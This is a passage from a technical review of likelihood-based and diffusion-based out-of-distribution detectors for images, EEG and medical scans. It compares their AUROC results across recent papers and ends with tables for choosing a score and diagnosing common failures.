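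Resultant matched or improved on the likelihood in all ten directions of its main test. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.945, compared with 0.855 for likelihood regret and 0.298 for the corrupted-data ratio. It was much weaker on GTSRB traffic signs, where the AUROC rose only from 0.395 to 0.530.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors often don't use pixel likelihoods. The papers introducing them usually compare them with the plain likelihood, but rarely with likelihood regret or a ratio that uses a second trained model.

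**Likelihood on image features.** In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained network, called an *encoder*, to turn each image into a list of features. They then train a diffusion model on the features of ID images and flag an input as OOD if the likelihood of its features falls below a threshold. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, but one trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned lower likelihood to SVHN.

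The encoder largely determines the result. With ImageNet as the ID set, the average AUROC over four OOD sets ranged from 0.638 to 0.952 across encoders. Ding and colleagues compare their method with detectors that use features or classifiers, but not with ratio, regret or parameter-gradient scores.

**Uncertainty in denoising.** Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and a diffusion model's denoiser predicts their average. EigenScore estimates how much these images vary, using the largest eigenvalues of their covariance, and treats large variation as a sign of an OOD input. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that a denoiser trained on ID data must have a larger error on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. However, their theorem shows only that a denoiser trained on the OOD data would do better on the OOD inputs. It does not compare the ID-trained denoiser's errors on the two kinds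 of input.

Javid and colleagues compare the reconstruction errors of OOD and in-distribution images and find that either can be larger. The difference in error is the sum of a mismatch term, which is never negative, and the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise. OOD images that are easy to denoise can therefore have the smaller error, much as low entropy can outweigh a KL divergence in the likelihood. Their detector, DUO, uses both the reconstruction error and how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image.

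On 12 dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, 0.584 for a diffusion model's likelihood and 0.576 for the compression score. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.876, much higher than most generative scores achieve on that pair.

The results for the two baselines need some caution. The likelihood's AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 was only 0.635, whereas the flows and VAEs in other papers reach at least 0.98. The compression correction usually has a large effect, but here it changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02, perhaps because one of its two terms was on too small a scale to matter. Both baselines' figures are identical to those in the EigenScore paper, so the DUO paper probably reused them rather than confirming them independently.

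**Diffusion trajectories.** Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, add noise to an image in five steps and measure the direction and curvature of its path. They tested this on six medical image sets, using either unseen classes from the same set or images from other sets as OOD inputs. A Glow likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.563 on unseen classes and 0.354 on other sets. A flow score based on the gradient with respect to the input averaged 0.773 and 0.862, and one version of their method averaged 0.833 and 0.937. On unseen classes of tissue images, that version scored 0.646, no better than Glow's 0.650. They did not test a ratio or regret score.

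Running a flow backwards should turn an ID image into 3,072 values that look like independent draws from N(0, 1). To check this, SITN uses the Anderson–Darling test to compare the sorted values with a Gaussian distribution, and the frequency spectrum to look for patterns across positions.

This catches inputs that the typicality test misses, such as the earlier Gaussian examples whose values all equal 1 or are all positive. On real images, SITN tends to flag large areas of constant colour even in familiar photographs, because the flow fails to turn them into proper noise. Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with likelihood, typicality and the compression score, and discussed likelihood regret without testing it.

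The averages below hide some much weaker results:

| Test | Likelihood, average | Likelihood, worst | New detector, average | New detector, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues: Resultant, 10 image pairs | 0.532 | 0.077 | 0.879 | 0.712 |
| Bomatter and colleagues: SITN, 6 image pairs | 0.581 | 0.105 | 0.916 | 0.671 |
| Bomatter and Gouk: SITN, 15 EEG changes | 0.522 | 0.016 | 0.903 | 0.604 |
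| Javid and colleagues: DUO, 12 image pairs | 0.584 | 0.480 | 0.897 | 0.544 |
| Abdi and colleagues: trajectories, unseen classes | 0.563 | 0.339 | 0.833 | 0.646 |

The rows use different data, so they cannot be used to rank the new detectors against each other. None of these papers compares its detector with a general-image ratio, single-shot fine-tuning or a parameter-gradient score. Only Li, Wang and colleagues compare theirs with likelihood regret and the corrupted-data ratio. It is therefore still unknown whether the newer detectors beat the strongest versions of the older scores.

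### Choosing a score and diagnosing a failure

The times below come from different papers and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Available data and model | Score to try first | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with few columns, and a flow | Plain likelihood threshold | One pass |
| A general image or language model, and a copy fine-tuned on ID data | Ratio score | Two passes |
| Images only, and an autoregressive model | Ratio score with a local reference | Two passes, one through a small network |
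| A VAE already in use | Likelihood regret, or the gradient score ROSE if speed matters | About 0.3–0.4 seconds, or 0.01 seconds |
| A Glow-type flow, without a reference | Layer-gradient score, or score test with typicality | One forward and one backward pass |
| A continuous flow | SITN | One backward run of the flow |
| A diffusion model | DUO | About 0.3 seconds |
| A good pretrained image encoder | Likelihood on its features | Under 0.001 seconds after encoding |
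| A large unlabelled batch with many OOD inputs | Likelihood gain after fine-tuning on the batch | Depends on batch size |
| Single inputs and plenty of time | Likelihood gain after single-shot fine-tuning | About 7 seconds |
| Examples of the OOD inputs to expect | An ordinary classifier | One pass |

Most failures leave a recognizable sign in the test results:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
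|---|---|---|
| Likelihood AUROC far below 0.5 | The OOD inputs are simpler or shorter than the ID inputs | Use a reference; reversing the sign would fail on complex inputs |
| Ratio AUROC far below 0.5 | A sign error, mismatched architectures, or a reference that favours the ID inputs | Compare both models' average log-likelihoods on each dataset |
| Random noise passes as ID | The compressed length outweighs the likelihood, or a short refit cannot learn noise | Check for mixed bits and nats; add a two-sided likelihood test |
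| ID inputs have large gains | The model memorizes each input, or a VAE's encoder does poorly on new ID inputs | Update fewer weights, take fewer steps or use altered copies; check the encoder on held-out data |
| Ratio scores are close to zero for every input | The reference is nearly a copy of the trained model | Corrupt its data more, or shorten a local model's horizon |
| More false alarms than intended | The cutoff comes from training data, or the familiar inputs have changed | Set it again on recent held-out inputs |
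| Near-perfect AUROC on similar photographs | The two sets differ in resizing or file format | Prepare both sets identically and repeat the test |
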